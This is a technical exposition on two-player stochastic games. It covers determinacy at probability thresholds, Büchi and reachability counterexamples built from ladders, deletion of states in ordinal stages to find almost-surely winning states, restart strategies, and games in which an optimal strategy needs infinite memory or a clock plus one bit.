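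The theorem also covers games in which only Minimizer's choices are finite. We can replace each of Maximizer's infinite choices with a ladder, which only adds the useless option of climbing forever. We can replace a chance state with infinitely many successors with a sequence of coin tosses that ends with probability 1, where each toss either selects the next successor on the list or leads to another toss. The new game is finitely branching, and whoever wins it can use the corresponding strategy in the original game.

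In a finitely branching reachability game with the threshold "more than c", the winner always has an MD strategy, as Kiefer and colleagues pointed out in 2017. If the game's value is at most c, Minimizer's optimal MD strategy wins. If the value is above c, Maximizer can win with an MD strategy taken from a large enough finite part of the game.

### A Büchi game with finite branching

For Büchi objectives, strong determinacy can fail even with finite branching. Kiefer and colleagues prove this with a game in which Minimizer has a ladder and loses if she stays on it forever. The game again starts with a fair coin toss. Heads leads to Maximizer's ladder and tails to Minimizer's. If Maximizer leaves his ladder at rung i, the token goes to a state t with probability 1 − 2^(−i), and if Minimizer leaves hers at rung j, it goes to t with probability 2^(−j). With the remaining probability, it goes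 to a state that is losing for Maximizer. Once the token reaches t or the losing state, it stays there. No state has more than two successors.

Maximizer wants to visit the marked states infinitely often. The marked states are t and all the rungs of Minimizer's ladder, but not the rungs of his own. If Minimizer climbs forever, she visits infinitely many marked rungs and Maximizer wins. If she leaves at some rung, she has visited only finitely many, which does not affect who wins. She can therefore climb as long as she likes but must eventually leave to avoid losing, so in effect she has to choose a number, as before.

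Let p(j) be the probability that she leaves at rung j, and p(∞) the probability that she never leaves. After tails, Maximizer then achieves his objective with probability

p(∞) + p(1)/2 + p(2)/4 + p(3)/8 + ...,

which is always positive. This expression has the same form as Maximizer's shortfall on his own ladder. If she leaves with the same probability p > 0 at every rung, it equals p/(1 + p), which tends to 0 as p does. At p = 0 it jumps to 1. Her half of the game therefore has value 0, but she has no optimal strategy there.

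The rest of the proof is the same as for the reachability game. For example, if Minimizer leaves with probability 0.01 at every rung, Maximizer succeeds after tails with probability about 0.0099. If he climbs to rung 8 of his own ladder, where he falls short by about 0.0039, his overall probability of success is about 0.503. Conversely, whenever Maximizer's strategy falls short by ε, Minimizer can climb to a rung where the risk is at most ε/2. Neither player has a winning strategy for "at least 1/2" or "more than 1/2", and using a biased coin again extends the result to every other threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

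This construction does not work for reachability, because a reachability objective cannot penalize Minimizer for staying on her ladder forever without also penalizing her for a short stay. If the marked rungs were targets, Maximizer would win as soon as the token reached the ladder, and if they were not, Minimizer could stay there forever without losing.

Value-preserving moves are enough for Minimizer in reachability games but not under the Büchi objective, so she has the same difficulty on her ladder as Maximizer has on his. All the rungs of her ladder have value 0, so climbing always preserves the value, but if she only climbs, Maximizer wins with probability 1.

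### Which thresholds always have a winner

The next table covers turn-based games. Most of its results for infinite games come from the 2017 paper by Kiefer and colleagues. "Yes" means that from every state of every game of the given kind, one of the players wins. "No" means that in some game of that kind, neither player wins at the threshold. The answers are the same for "at least c" and "more than c".

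| Objective | States and branching | Threshold 0 or 1 | Threshold strictly between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability or safety | finitely many states | yes | yes |
| Reachability or safety | countable, finitely branching | yes | yes |
| Reachability or safety | countable, infinitely branching | yes | no |
| Büchi, co-Büchi or parity | finitely many states | yes | yes |
| Büchi, co-Büchi or parity | countable, finitely branching | yes | no |
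| Büchi, co-Büchi or parity | countable, infinitely branching | yes | no |
| Any Borel objective | countable, any branching | yes | no |

Safety has the same rows as reachability because the players can swap roles. If Maximizer wants to reach the target with probability at least c, Minimizer wants to avoid it with probability more than 1 − c. The same swap turns the Büchi counterexample into one for co-Büchi. Parity objectives include both, so determinacy fails for them too.

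Even where the table has a "no", there can be smaller classes of games in which every threshold has a winner. One such class, described in the third section, is the reachability games whose values accumulate only at 0. Maximizer has optimal strategies in these games, so Brožek only had to prove that thresholds of the form "more than v" have a winner. Minimizer can lack a value-preserving move only at a state of value 0, because an infimum above 0 that no successor attains would be another accumulation point.

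At some of these states of value 0, Maximizer has a strategy that reaches the target with positive probability against every reply. If he can bring the token to such a state with positive probability without losing value on the way, he can exceed v. If he cannot, Minimizer can avoid all such states and has an optimal strategy in the rest of the game. The variant of the coin-toss game in which heads leads straight to the target belongs to this class, and Maximizer wins it for "more than 1/2". The full game does not, because the values after Maximizer's choice accumulate at 1.

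In both the reachability and the Büchi counterexample, each player lacks an optimal strategy from some state. Brožek conjectured in 2011 that every counterexample to strong determinacy has this property, meaning that a turn-based game is strongly determined if one of the players has an optimal strategy from every state. He did not know whether this was true even for reachability.

### Finite games with simultaneous moves

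The corresponding statement is false when the players move simultaneously, even in a finite game. Asadi and colleagues show this with a variant of the snowball game. In the original game, Maximizer has no optimal strategy for getting home, but Minimizer wins for the threshold "at least 1" because she has a hyperoptimal strategy. She throws with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. If Maximizer never runs, there is a probability of about 0.578 that she never throws and he stays in hiding forever. If he runs with positive probability in some round, she may throw in that round, so he gets home with probability below 1.

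In the variant, the snowballs explode, so if Minimizer throws while Maximizer hides, Maximizer gets only half the payoff, which is equivalent to getting home with probability 1/2. The other rules stay the same.

This game has value 1/2. Minimizer can hold Maximizer to 1/2 by throwing with probability 1/2 in every round, so she has an optimal strategy. Maximizer can secure (1 − p)/2 by running with a small probability p > 0 in every round, but he cannot secure 1/2. If he never runs, she never throws, and he never gets home. Otherwise she can wait until the first round in which he runs with positive probability p and throw in that round, which leaves him with (1 − p)/2.

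Minimizer has no hyperoptimal strategy. Let q(n) be the probability that she throws in round n if the game is still going. If q(n) is above 1/2 in every round, Maximizer can always hide and get 1/2, because she will eventually throw. If q(n) is at most 1/2 in some round n, he can hide until then and run in that round. He gets 1/2 if she throws earlier, and at least 1/2 if she does not. So neither player can secure the threshold "at least 1/2", even though the game has only finitely many states and Minimizer has an optimal strategy.

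A hyperoptimal strategy can be simple when one exists. In the original snowball game, Minimizer needs infinitely many memory settings if Maximizer can see them, because he has a reply that attains the value against any strategy with finite public memory. But a secret coin toss before the game is enough. If it lands heads, she never throws, and if it lands tails, she throws with probability 1/2 in every round. Asadi and colleagues prove that, in finite concurrent safety games, if the player with the safety objective has a hyperoptimal strategy, she has one of this kind, which secretly chooses between two memoryless optimal strategies at each state. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a player can guarantee strictly more than a given rational threshold in games with only one state where play can continue, such as the two snowball games.

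## States of value one from which no strategy wins with certainty

From a state of value 1, Maximizer can win with probability as close to 1 as he likes, but he may have no strategy that wins with probability exactly 1. If he has one, the state is called almost-surely winning. In finite turn-based games with the usual objectives, every state of value 1 is almost-surely winning because Maximizer has optimal strategies. Gimbert and Horn (2008), in *Optimal Strategies in Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Tail Winning Conditions*, proved that both players have optimal strategies in these games for every prefix-independent objective, such as Büchi or parity, where no finite beginning of a play affects who wins.

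We can therefore find the almost-surely winning states of such a finite game by deleting every state of value below 1, together with the edges into it. One deletion is enough because a finite game has a gap between 1 and its next-largest value. As the third section showed, such a gap lets Maximizer avoid value-lowering moves and still come arbitrarily close to the value, so the remaining states still have value 1 after the deletion.

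The basic ladder has no such gap. The first deletion removes its exits, which leaves the rungs with value 0, and a second deletion removes the rungs. In other games, two deletions are not enough.

### Ladders on top of ladders

The game consists of the basic ladder, called ladder 1, and further ladders 2, 3, 4 and so on, and Minimizer owns no states. If Maximizer leaves ladder n + 1 at rung i, the token reaches the target with probability 1 − 2^(−i) and otherwise goes to the foot of ladder n.

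On ladder n, Maximizer gets up to n tries. If he leaves at rung 1 each time, he misses the target with probability 2^(−n), and he can lower this probability by climbing higher. Every rung of every ladder has value 1, but none is almost-surely winning, because he has only finitely many tries and each fails with positive probability.

We delete states in rounds, starting with round 0. Each round removes all states whose value is below 1 in the remaining game. Maximizer loses if he has no move. An exit is the chance state that the token enters when Maximizer leaves a rung.

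Round 0 removes the losing state and the exits of ladder 1. It keeps the other exits, because they lead only to the target and to states of value 1. The rungs of ladder 1 now have value 0, which lowers the value of the exit at rung i of ladder 2 from 1 to 1 − 2^(−i). Round 1 therefore removes the rungs of ladder 1 and the exits of ladder 2. The rungs of ladder 2 are not removed until round 2, because at the start of round 1 their exits are still present and have values arbitrarily close to 1. The same happens to each ladder in turn.

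A larger game adds a row of Maximizer's states w(1), w(2), w(3) and so on. At w(n) he can enter ladder n at its foot or move on to w(n + 1). After any finite number of rounds, all sufficiently tall ladders are still intact, so every state in the row has value 1 and survives. After all the finite rounds, no ladder is left. Maximizer can then only move along the row forever without reaching the target, so one more deletion removes the row.

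| Stage | States removed |
|---|---|
| 0 | the losing state and the exits of ladder 1 |
| 1 | the rungs of ladder 1 and the exits of ladder 2 |
| 2 | the rungs of ladder 2 and the exits of ladder 3 |
| n | the rungs of ladder n and the exits of ladder n + 1 |
| after all finite stages | the row |

In this game, the number of the stage that removes a rung equals the number of tries Maximizer has on that rung. On the row he can have as many tries as he likes, but he must set a maximum before the first. If he chooses a thousand, the probability that they all fail is positive and at most 2^(−1000).

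### Counting past the finite stages

We number the stages with ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and ω·2 comes after all of these. At stage ω, we take away everything that the finite stages removed, then look for states of value below 1 in what is left.

The proof below uses two facts about ordinals. Any nonempty collection of them has a smallest member, which makes proofs by induction possible. It follows that every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. For example, a decreasing sequence that starts at ω must next go to some whole number n, and can then fall at most n more times.

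Deletion can also continue beyond ω. Suppose we add a ladder from which a failed exit leads to w(1). Its exits are deleted at stage ω and its rungs at stage ω + 1. On this ladder, Maximizer has one try before he must choose how many more he wants. Further ladders on top of it are deleted at stages ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on, and a second row from which he can enter any of them is deleted at stage ω·2. We can reach any countable ordinal by continuing to add a ladder for each successor ordinal and a row for each limit ordinal. Deletion in a countable game always ends at a countable ordinal, because every stage before the last removes at least one state and there are only countably many.

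Kiefer and colleagues' 2017 paper illustrates repeated deletion with a similar reachability game. Minimizer again owns no states, and every state has finitely many successors. The successors of each chance state are equally likely, whereas the exit probability in the game above changes from rung to rung. Each state is labelled with the stage that removes it, and the labels again run through all the whole numbers to ω. Only the states labelled 0 have value below 1.

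In their game, one of Maximizer's states remains after every stage because it has an edge directly to the target. Taking this edge is his only way to win with probability 1. We can get the same effect here by adding a state from which he can move either to the target or to w(1). Both moves preserve the value 1, but after moving to w(1) he can no longer win with probability 1.

A state can also survive deletion without having an edge to the target. In a repeating ladder, a failed exit leads back to the foot of the same ladder, so Maximizer can try as often as he needs to. If he leaves at rung 1 every time, each try succeeds with probability 1/2, so he reaches the target with probability 1. All the rungs and exits have value 1, and deletion removes none of them.

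### The winner at threshold 1

Kiefer and colleagues proved that this procedure finds the almost-surely winning states in every countable turn-based game, for any Borel objective and with finite or infinite branching. Maximizer has a strategy that achieves the objective with probability 1 from any surviving state, while from any deleted state Minimizer has a single strategy that keeps the probability below 1 against every reply. These games are therefore always determined for the threshold "at least 1".

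The proof has to allow for objectives that depend on the beginning of the play. Suppose Maximizer can wait at a state for as many steps as he likes before leaving, after which chance tosses a fair coin forever. If he leaves after i steps, he wins if at least one of the first i tosses lands heads. His probability of winning is therefore 1 − 2^(−i), as on the basic ladder, although the graph is finite. During the tosses, this probability depends on how long he waited, which cannot be determined from the current state.

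Kiefer and colleagues therefore make each finite history a separate state. The new game still has only countably many states, and paths that separate never rejoin. Each state now determines the history that led to it, so it has a definite value for any objective. In the example, the waiting state becomes a ladder of states, one for each number of steps waited.

They then delete states in stages until every remaining state has value 1. After that, only Maximizer can move the token from a surviving state to a deleted one. If chance or Minimizer can move from s to a state deleted at stage α, then s also has value below 1 at that stage and is deleted too, unless it was deleted earlier. For example, if Minimizer owns a state with edges to the target and to the foot of ladder 1, that state is deleted at stage 1 along with the ladder's rungs.

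### Minimizer's strategy from a deleted state

Suppose stage α removes s. In the game left at the start of that stage, s has value below 1, so Minimizer has a strategy that keeps Maximizer's probability of winning from s at or below some r < 1. She follows it in the full game until he moves to a state that an earlier stage removed, then switches to her strategy for that state. Each switch is to a strategy from a stage with a smaller ordinal, so she switches only finitely often in any play.

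The proof that this works is by induction on α. The induction hypothesis is that her strategies work from every state removed at an earlier stage. Suppose Maximizer uses an arbitrary strategy. If the token has probability 0 of entering a removed state, play stays in the smaller game and he succeeds with probability at most r. Otherwise, since there are countably many states, the token enters a particular removed state with positive probability. By the induction hypothesis, he fails with positive probability from there, and therefore also overall.

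This argument gives no single upper bound below 1 on the winning probabilities of all Maximizer's strategies, and on the ladders no such bound exists. To prevent a certain win, Minimizer only needs each of Maximizer's strategies to fail with positive probability, however small.

### Maximizer's strategy of restarts

After the deletions, every surviving state has value 1 in the remaining game. From each of these states, Maximizer therefore has a strategy that never leaves the surviving states and guarantees the objective with probability at least 2/3. He begins with the strategy for his starting state. At each point in the play, his current strategy's guarantee is the infimum, over everything Minimizer might do from then on, of the probability that the strategy achieves the objective. If this guarantee falls below 1/3, he drops the strategy and starts the one for his current state, which guarantees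 at least 2/3.

On the repeating ladder, for example, he might start with the poor plan of leaving at rung 2 and, if that fails, climbing forever. From the foot, this plan alone reaches the target with probability 3/4. If the exit fails, that probability drops to 0, so he restarts the plan and leaves at rung 2 again. The probability that he needs at least n restarts is 4^(−n), so he reaches the target with probability 1.

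In general, Minimizer can cause the next restart with probability at most 1/2. Suppose she could cause it with probability p. At the moment when Maximizer would restart, his old strategy is worth less than 1/3, so she has replies that hold it to at most 1/3 if he keeps to it. By first playing for a restart and then using these replies, she would hold the old strategy to at most

p·(1/3) + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p/3.

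But it was worth at least 2/3 when he started it, so p ≤ 1/2. The same bound holds after every restart, so he makes at least n restarts with probability at most 2^(−n), and infinitely many with probability 0.

The argument also works with numbers other than 2/3 and 1/3. If each new strategy is worth at least a, and Maximizer restarts when the worth falls below b < a, the same calculation gives p ≤ (1 − a)/(1 − b). For example, a = 0.9 and b = 1/3 give a bound of 0.15.

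We still have to show that he wins after the last restart. From then on, his strategy always guarantees him at least a 1/3 chance of winning. We use Lévy's zero-one law to show that he therefore wins with probability 1. Under this law, once both players' strategies are fixed, the probability of any event given the play so far tends, with probability 1, to 1 if the event happens and to 0 if it does not.

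After the last restart, the probability that Maximizer achieves the objective, given the play so far, never falls below 1/3, so it cannot tend to 0. By Lévy's zero-one law, he therefore achieves the objective with probability 1.

Maximizer cannot know during the play that a restart was his last, so the formal proof treats each number of restarts separately. For each k, it considers the strategy that makes at most k restarts and applies the law to the event that the objective holds or the number of restarts is not k. This shows that the probability that a play has exactly k restarts and still fails is 0. Summing over all k gives a total failure probability of 0.

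### What the theorem added for infinite games

Kiefer and colleagues took the idea of restarts from Gimbert and Horn, who used it in finite games to attain any value, not just 1. Gimbert and Horn first remove all of Maximizer's moves that lower the value and all of Minimizer's moves that raise it. If m is the smallest positive value, Maximizer begins with a strategy within m/4 of optimal, and restarts when its worth has fallen about m/2 below the value of the current state. They show that he makes a first restart with probability at most

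(1 + m/4)/(1 + m/2).

For m = 1/2 the bound is 0.9. It is below 1 whenever m is positive, but it tends to 1 as m tends to 0, and an infinite game may have no smallest positive value. Kiefer and colleagues do not need m, because they use restarts only on states with value exactly 1.

In *Solving Simple Stochastic Tail Games* (2010), Gimbert and Horn showed that in a finite game with a prefix-independent objective, one of the players always wins at the threshold "at least 1". They hoped the result would extend beyond such games. The 2017 theorem extends it to countably many states and does not require prefix independence. Gimbert and Horn's results for finite games are stronger in another respect, since optimal strategies give a winner at every threshold. Their paper also gives an algorithm that computes the values of a finite game by repeatedly determining who can win with probability 1.

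A strategy that is ε-optimal at the start can become very bad later in the play. For example, the plan to try once and then climb forever is very bad after its only try. Gimbert and Kelmendi (2014), in *Submixing and Shift-Invariant Stochastic Games*, use restarts to avoid this problem in finite games. They prove that, for every prefix-independent payoff and every ε > 0, some strategies remain ε-optimal after every possible history.

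### Threshold 0 and the thresholds in between

Swapping the players turns the theorem into one about the threshold "more than 0". Either Maximizer has a strategy that succeeds with positive probability against every reply, or Minimizer has one that keeps this probability at 0. The two remaining cases, "at least 0" and "more than 1", are trivial.

Kiefer and colleagues note that a reachability game with the threshold "more than 0" amounts to a game without chance. Maximizer needs only one possible path to the target, so we can treat every chance state as if he owned it. We can then find his winning states by adding states in stages, starting with the target. We add a Maximizer or chance state once at least one of its successors has been added, and a Minimizer state once all of its successors have been added.

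This process can continue past the finite stages. In the earlier example where Minimizer chooses how many steps the token takes to the target, her state joins only at stage ω. From any state that joins, Maximizer can move to a state that joined at an earlier stage, a random move leads to one with positive probability, and Minimizer has no other choice. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the token reaches the target with positive probability. From the states that never join, Minimizer can avoid the target with certainty. MD strategies suffice for both players.

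The proof for threshold 1 does not work for thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, where the coin-toss game of Brázdil and colleagues shows that the result is false. Minimizer's induction relies on the fact that no probability exceeds 1, so if Maximizer risks failure after one outcome of a coin toss, he cannot make up for it after the other. With a threshold of 1/2 he can, so we cannot delete the start of the coin-toss game merely because he has to give something up after heads.

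Restarts fail for a different reason, which is that Maximizer may have no better strategy to switch to. Suppose his best move is a fair gamble between the target and a losing state. Half the time he reaches the losing state, where every strategy is worth 0. From the states that survive at threshold 1, however, he can always find a new strategy worth at least 2/3.

### Certain wins without memory

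The restart strategy may depend on the whole history of the play, since Maximizer has to track the current value of his strategy. For reachability, he needs no memory if Minimizer has finitely many choices in each state. Kiefer and colleagues proved in 2022 that in a concurrent game with finite action sets, a single memoryless randomized (MR) strategy wins almost surely from every state where this is possible. Their 2017 paper had already shown that in finitely branching turn-based games, whichever player wins at the threshold "at least 1" can win with a memoryless deterministic (MD) strategy.

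The 2022 proof first restricts the game to the almost-surely winning states. The basic ladder shows that restricting it to the states of value 1 would not work. The proof then goes through a list in which every state occurs infinitely often. For the ith entry, it finds a memoryless strategy that reaches the target with probability at least 1 − 2^(−i) without leaving some finite region. It then fixes Maximizer's choices to match this strategy at every state in the region where the strategy has a positive chance of success.

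All states remain almost-surely winning after these choices are fixed. The region is finite, so the smallest such chance, λ, is positive. If the token keeps returning to the states with fixed choices, or stays among them forever, it reaches the target with probability 1. If it eventually leaves them for good, Maximizer can follow an almost-surely winning strategy elsewhere. The proof can then move on to the next entry on the list. Since each state occurs infinitely often on the list, the final strategy succeeds from it with probability at least 1 − 2^(−i) for infinitely many i, and therefore with probability 1.

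For the Büchi objective in finitely branching turn-based games, Kiefer and colleagues get MD strategies by changing the deletion rule. Each stage now removes the states from which Maximizer cannot reach a surviving marked state, after at least one step, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. It also removes any state from which chance or Minimizer can lead the token to a removed state. This second rule is necessary because reaching a marked state does not help Maximizer if that state is a dead end for him. When the deletions stop, he has an MD strategy that reaches a marked state with probability 1 from every surviving state and never leaves the surviving states. If he follows it forever, he visits marked states infinitely often with probability 1.

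## An optimal strategy that exists but needs infinite memory

Ornstein showed that if a countable MDP has an optimal reachability strategy, it also has an optimal one that is memoryless and deterministic. Kiefer and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that this result does not carry over to two-player games. It fails even if every state has finitely many successors.

The proof that finitely branching reachability games are strongly determined shows a possible reason for needing infinite memory. In that proof, Maximizer had to secure at least half of any increase in value that Minimizer gave him. To do so, he had to remember how large the increase was, and there may be infinitely many possible sizes.

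### Gifts of shrinking size

Minimizer owns the states m(1), m(2), m(3) and so on, and play starts at m(1). At m(k) she can continue or leave. If she continues, with probability 1/2 a fair coin decides the winner, and otherwise the token moves to m(k+1). If she leaves, the token goes to the target with probability 2^(−k), and otherwise to the foot of a ladder that belongs to Maximizer. If he leaves the ladder at rung i, he reaches the target with probability 1/2 − 2^(−(i+1)) and otherwise loses. No state has more than three successors.

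If Minimizer always continues, the coin eventually decides the play with probability 1, so Maximizer reaches the target with probability exactly 1/2. The ladder also has value 1/2, although no strategy attains it there. By leaving at m(k), Minimizer therefore raises the value from 1/2 to

2^(−k) + (1 − 2^(−k))/2 = 1/2 + 2^(−(k+1)).

In their 2022 paper, Kiefer and colleagues call such an increase a gift. Here the gift is 2^(−(k+1)), which shrinks as k grows. Maximizer can afford to lose some value on the ladder if he loses no more than the gift. If he leaves at rung k, he reaches the target with probability

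2^(−k) + (1 − 2^(−k))·(1/2 − 2^(−(k+1))) = 1/2 + 2^(−(2k+1)),

which is just above 1/2. Leaving at a later rung is better still. The table shows his probability of reaching the target once Minimizer has decided to leave at m(k).

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he leaves at rung 1 | 0.625 | 0.438 | 0.344 | 0.297 |
| rung 2 | 0.688 | 0.531 | 0.453 | 0.414 |
| rung 3 | 0.719 | 0.578 | 0.508 | 0.473 |
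| rung 4 | 0.734 | 0.602 | 0.535 | 0.502 |

So Maximizer has an optimal strategy from m(1), which is to remember k and leave the ladder at rung k. Maximizer reaches the target with probability at least 1/2 whether or not Minimizer ever leaves her row, and the value is therefore 1/2.

Now suppose that his memory has only finitely many settings. In each setting, his probability of reaching the target from the foot of the ladder is below 1/2, so with finitely many settings there is a smallest shortfall y > 0. If Minimizer leaves at m(k), he then reaches the target with probability at most

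1/2 + 2^(−(k+1)) − (1 − 2^(−k))·y,

which is below 1/2 as soon as 2^(−k) < y. She can continue until she reaches such a k. If the coin decides the play before then, he still gets only 1/2, so overall he gets less than 1/2. Randomizing or hiding his memory does not help him, because she needs to know only y and not his current setting.

For example, if he always leaves at rung 10, she can leave at m(11). The token gets that far with probability 2^(−10), and from there he reaches the target with probability about 0.49976. Over the whole game, his probability of reaching the target is below 1/2 by about one part in four million, so his strategy is not optimal.

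In the same example, he can come within any ε of the value without memory, since always leaving at rung N puts him at most 2^(−(N+1)) below it. He needs infinite memory only to attain the value exactly. For Büchi objectives in MDPs, by contrast, optimal strategies can be memoryless where they exist, but coming within ε of the value can require infinite memory.

### Kučera's original example

The first example is Proposition 5.7.b in Kučera's chapter on turn-based games. In his lecture slides, he draws the game with three rows of states and two additional states, with all probabilities equal to 1/2. He states the result for one-counter games, so an optimal strategy can require infinite memory even in a game with a short finite description.

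The game with the gifts also fits this model. While the token moves along Minimizer's row, the counter holds k. When she leaves, the counter runs down to 0, with one fair coin toss for each unit. If every toss lands heads, which has probability 2^(−k), the token goes to the target. Otherwise, Maximizer starts on the ladder with the counter at 0 and uses it to count rungs. The counter then no longer holds k, which he needs to know.

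Kiefer and colleagues noted in 2017 that Kučera's result holds with the threshold "at least c" for any c strictly between 0 and 1. We can adapt the game with the gifts by letting the coin land heads with probability c and giving rung i the value c·(1 − 2^(−i)). Maximizer may then have to climb further to lose less than the gift. For c = 0.9, leaving at rung k + 4 is always enough.

### Four conditions that make memory unnecessary

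In the same paper, Kiefer and colleagues prove that the winner of a finitely branching reachability game has an MD strategy if any of four conditions holds, but none of them holds in the game with the gifts.

| Condition | How the game violates it |
|---|---|
| Maximizer has no move that lowers the value | Leaving the ladder at rung i lowers it from 1/2 to 1/2 − 2^(−(i+1)) |
| Minimizer has no move that raises the value | Leaving at m(k) raises it from 1/2 to 1/2 + 2^(−(k+1)) |
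| The threshold is "at least 1" | The threshold is "at least 1/2" |
| The threshold is strict, "more than c" | The threshold is not strict |

If we change the threshold to "more than 1/2", Minimizer wins without memory by always continuing. We explained in the fifth section why the winner never needs memory at a strict threshold.

Under the first condition, Maximizer has a single MD strategy that is optimal from every state, which is a stronger result than the existence of a winner at the threshold. Kiefer and colleagues build this strategy by going through the same kind of list of states as in the proof about certain wins. For the ith entry, they fix Maximizer's moves in a finite part of the game large enough for him to come within 2^(−i) of the value.

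They then have to check that fixing these moves leaves every value unchanged. Let ε > 0. Maximizer begins with a strategy within ε/2 of optimal. As before, the token reaches the target with probability 1 if it stays among the states with fixed moves or keeps coming back to them. When it leaves them for the kth time, he starts a new strategy within ε/2^(k+1) of optimal. No move of his lowers the value, so he loses only these errors, which add up to at most ε:

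ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + ... = ε.

Since ε was arbitrary, the values have not changed, and the proof ends in the same way as the one about certain wins.

The basic ladder shows where this proof needs the first condition. In a finite part with N rungs, an optimal strategy is to climb to rung N and leave. Fixing these moves would lower the value of each of the N rungs from 1 to 1 − 2^(−N), and no later step could restore it.

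Under the second condition, Maximizer may still have moves that lower the value. Kiefer and colleagues delete these moves in stages, much as they deleted states in the previous section. If the value of a state eventually falls, Minimizer has an MD strategy that keeps Maximizer strictly below that state's original value. If it never falls, the first condition holds in the remaining game, and Maximizer has an MD strategy that attains the value. This result applies to every finitely branching MDP in which Maximizer is the only player, because Minimizer has no moves.

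The third condition works for a similar reason. Minimizer cannot give a gift at a state of value 1, because no value is higher than 1. To win with certainty, Maximizer must stay among states of value 1, so he never receives a gift that could make up for a loss.

### A game where a clock is not enough

In the game with the gifts, Maximizer has an optimal Markov strategy because he can work out k from the current rung and the time. It takes two steps to get from one of Minimizer's states to the next, and two to get from m(k) to the foot of the ladder, so the token reaches rung i at step 2k + i − 1.

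Kiefer and colleagues describe another finitely branching game in which Maximizer has an optimal strategy but no optimal Markov strategy. Minimizer owns states u(1), u(2), u(3) and so on, and Maximizer owns s(1), s(2), s(3) and so on. Play starts at u(1).

At u(i), Minimizer can go up or right. Going up moves the token to s(i). Going right moves it to s(i) with probability 1/2, to the target with probability 1/4 − 2^(−(i+1)), and to a losing state otherwise. At s(i), Maximizer can go right to u(i+1), or go down and reach the target with probability 1/2 − 2^(−(i+1)).

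The value of u(i) is 1/2 − (2/3)·2^(−i), and the value of s(i) is 1/2 − (1/3)·2^(−i). Going down gives him a probability between these two values.

| i | Value of u(i) | Going down at s(i) | Value of s(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.458 |

If both players always go right, Maximizer gets exactly the value. If Minimizer goes up at u(i), he gains 2^(−i)/3. If he goes down at s(i), he loses 2^(−i)/6, which is half of that gain. He plays optimally by going right until she goes up, and then going down at once.

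Maximizer cannot always go right, because Minimizer could then always go up, giving him infinitely many gifts that he never uses to reach the target. So if he has no memory, he must go down with positive probability at some s(i). If Minimizer then always goes right, the token still reaches the first such state with positive probability, and Maximizer gives up value there without having received a gift.

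A clock does not help Maximizer, because the token arrives at s(i) at the same time whichever way Minimizer went. One bit of memory is enough, because he only needs to remember whether she has gone up, and he can see the size of the gift from the current state.

Neither finite memory alone nor a clock alone is enough for all games. Suppose a fair coin toss at the start decides whether the players play this game or the one with the ladder. Maximizer has an optimal strategy for the combined game, but it has to be optimal whichever game is chosen, and each kind of memory on its own fails in a different one of the two games.

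### A clock and one bit

Kiefer and colleagues prove that in a finitely branching reachability game, if Maximizer has an optimal strategy from the start, he has a deterministic one that uses only a clock and one bit of memory. This holds even if Minimizer can see the bit.

They first delete all of Minimizer's value-raising moves. This leaves the values unchanged, because her optimal MD strategy never uses these moves. The second condition now holds, so Maximizer has a single MD strategy that is optimal from every state where he has an optimal strategy. In the original game, he can follow this strategy for as long as she makes no value-raising moves.

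Once Minimizer has given a gift, Maximizer can lose that much value without falling below the original value. The bit records that she gave a gift, but not how large it was. The clock gives him a lower bound on its size. With finite branching there are only finitely many histories of n steps, so the gifts she could have given by step n have a smallest size, ε(n) > 0. If he then comes within ε(n) of the current value, he loses no more than he received.

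But the MD strategy that comes within ε(n) can change with n, and it may be good only from finitely many states. Kiefer and colleagues therefore divide time into phases of fixed lengths, which alternate between two purposes:

- In odd phases, Maximizer follows the optimal MD strategy if the bit records no gift. Each phase is long enough for him to reach the target with probability at least half the value of the state where the phase began, if Minimizer gives no gift during it.
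- In even phases, he uses a gift that the bit has recorded. He follows an MD strategy chosen for that phase, which comes within ε(n) of the value before the phase ends, where n is the step at which it begins. Only finitely many states are possible at step n, so one strategy can be good from all of them.

If he receives a gift during an odd phase, he sets the bit and makes only value-preserving moves until the next even phase.

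He may fail to record a gift he receives during an even phase. At the start of the next odd phase, he checks whether he still has an optimal strategy from the current state. If he does, he can ignore any gift and continue as before. If not, she must have given him a gift, so he sets the bit.

The theorem also requires finite branching at chance states. Kiefer and colleagues show this with a game in which chance first picks a number i with probability 2^(−i). Minimizer can then let the token go to the target with probability 1 − 2^(−i), or send it to the foot of the basic ladder, where rung i also succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−i). The value at the start is

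1/2·1/2 + 1/4·3/4 + 1/8·7/8 + ... = 2/3.

Maximizer plays optimally by leaving the ladder at rung i, which gives him exactly what Minimizer refused him. He has to remember i, because the token always reaches the ladder at the same step and so he cannot infer i from a clock. Even a clock combined with any finite amount of private memory is not enough, although each player has at most two choices at every state.

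In earlier proofs we could replace infinite branching at a chance state with a sequence of coin tosses. Here, the number of tosses would depend on i, so a player could infer i from the clock.

### Optimal strategies in finite games

In a finite game, Minimizer cannot give arbitrarily small gifts. In 2024, Kiefer and colleagues used this fact to give a simpler proof of a theorem by Bordais and colleagues, which states that Maximizer needs no memory to play optimally in finite concurrent reachability games, wherever he has an optimal strategy. The new proof also works when Maximizer has infinitely many actions.

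The proof uses leaks, as in the first section. In the states where Maximizer has an optimal strategy, he follows a memoryless strategy that is optimal as long as Minimizer gives no gifts. There are finitely many states, and Minimizer has finitely many actions at each, so all her gifts from these states have size at least 2δ for some fixed δ > 0. If a gift takes the token to a state where Maximizer has no optimal strategy, he follows a memoryless strategy there that comes within δ of the value in a leaky version of the game.

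The gift is large enough to offset both this loss of δ and an additional leak, which makes him lose the game immediately with probability δ whenever she gives a gift. His expected value therefore never falls below the value at the start, even with the leaks. Because of the leaks, infinitely many gifts occur with probability 0. Once the gifts stop, he makes steady progress towards the target. He therefore attains the value in the leaky game, and he does at least as well in the original game, since the leaks can only lower his chance of winning.

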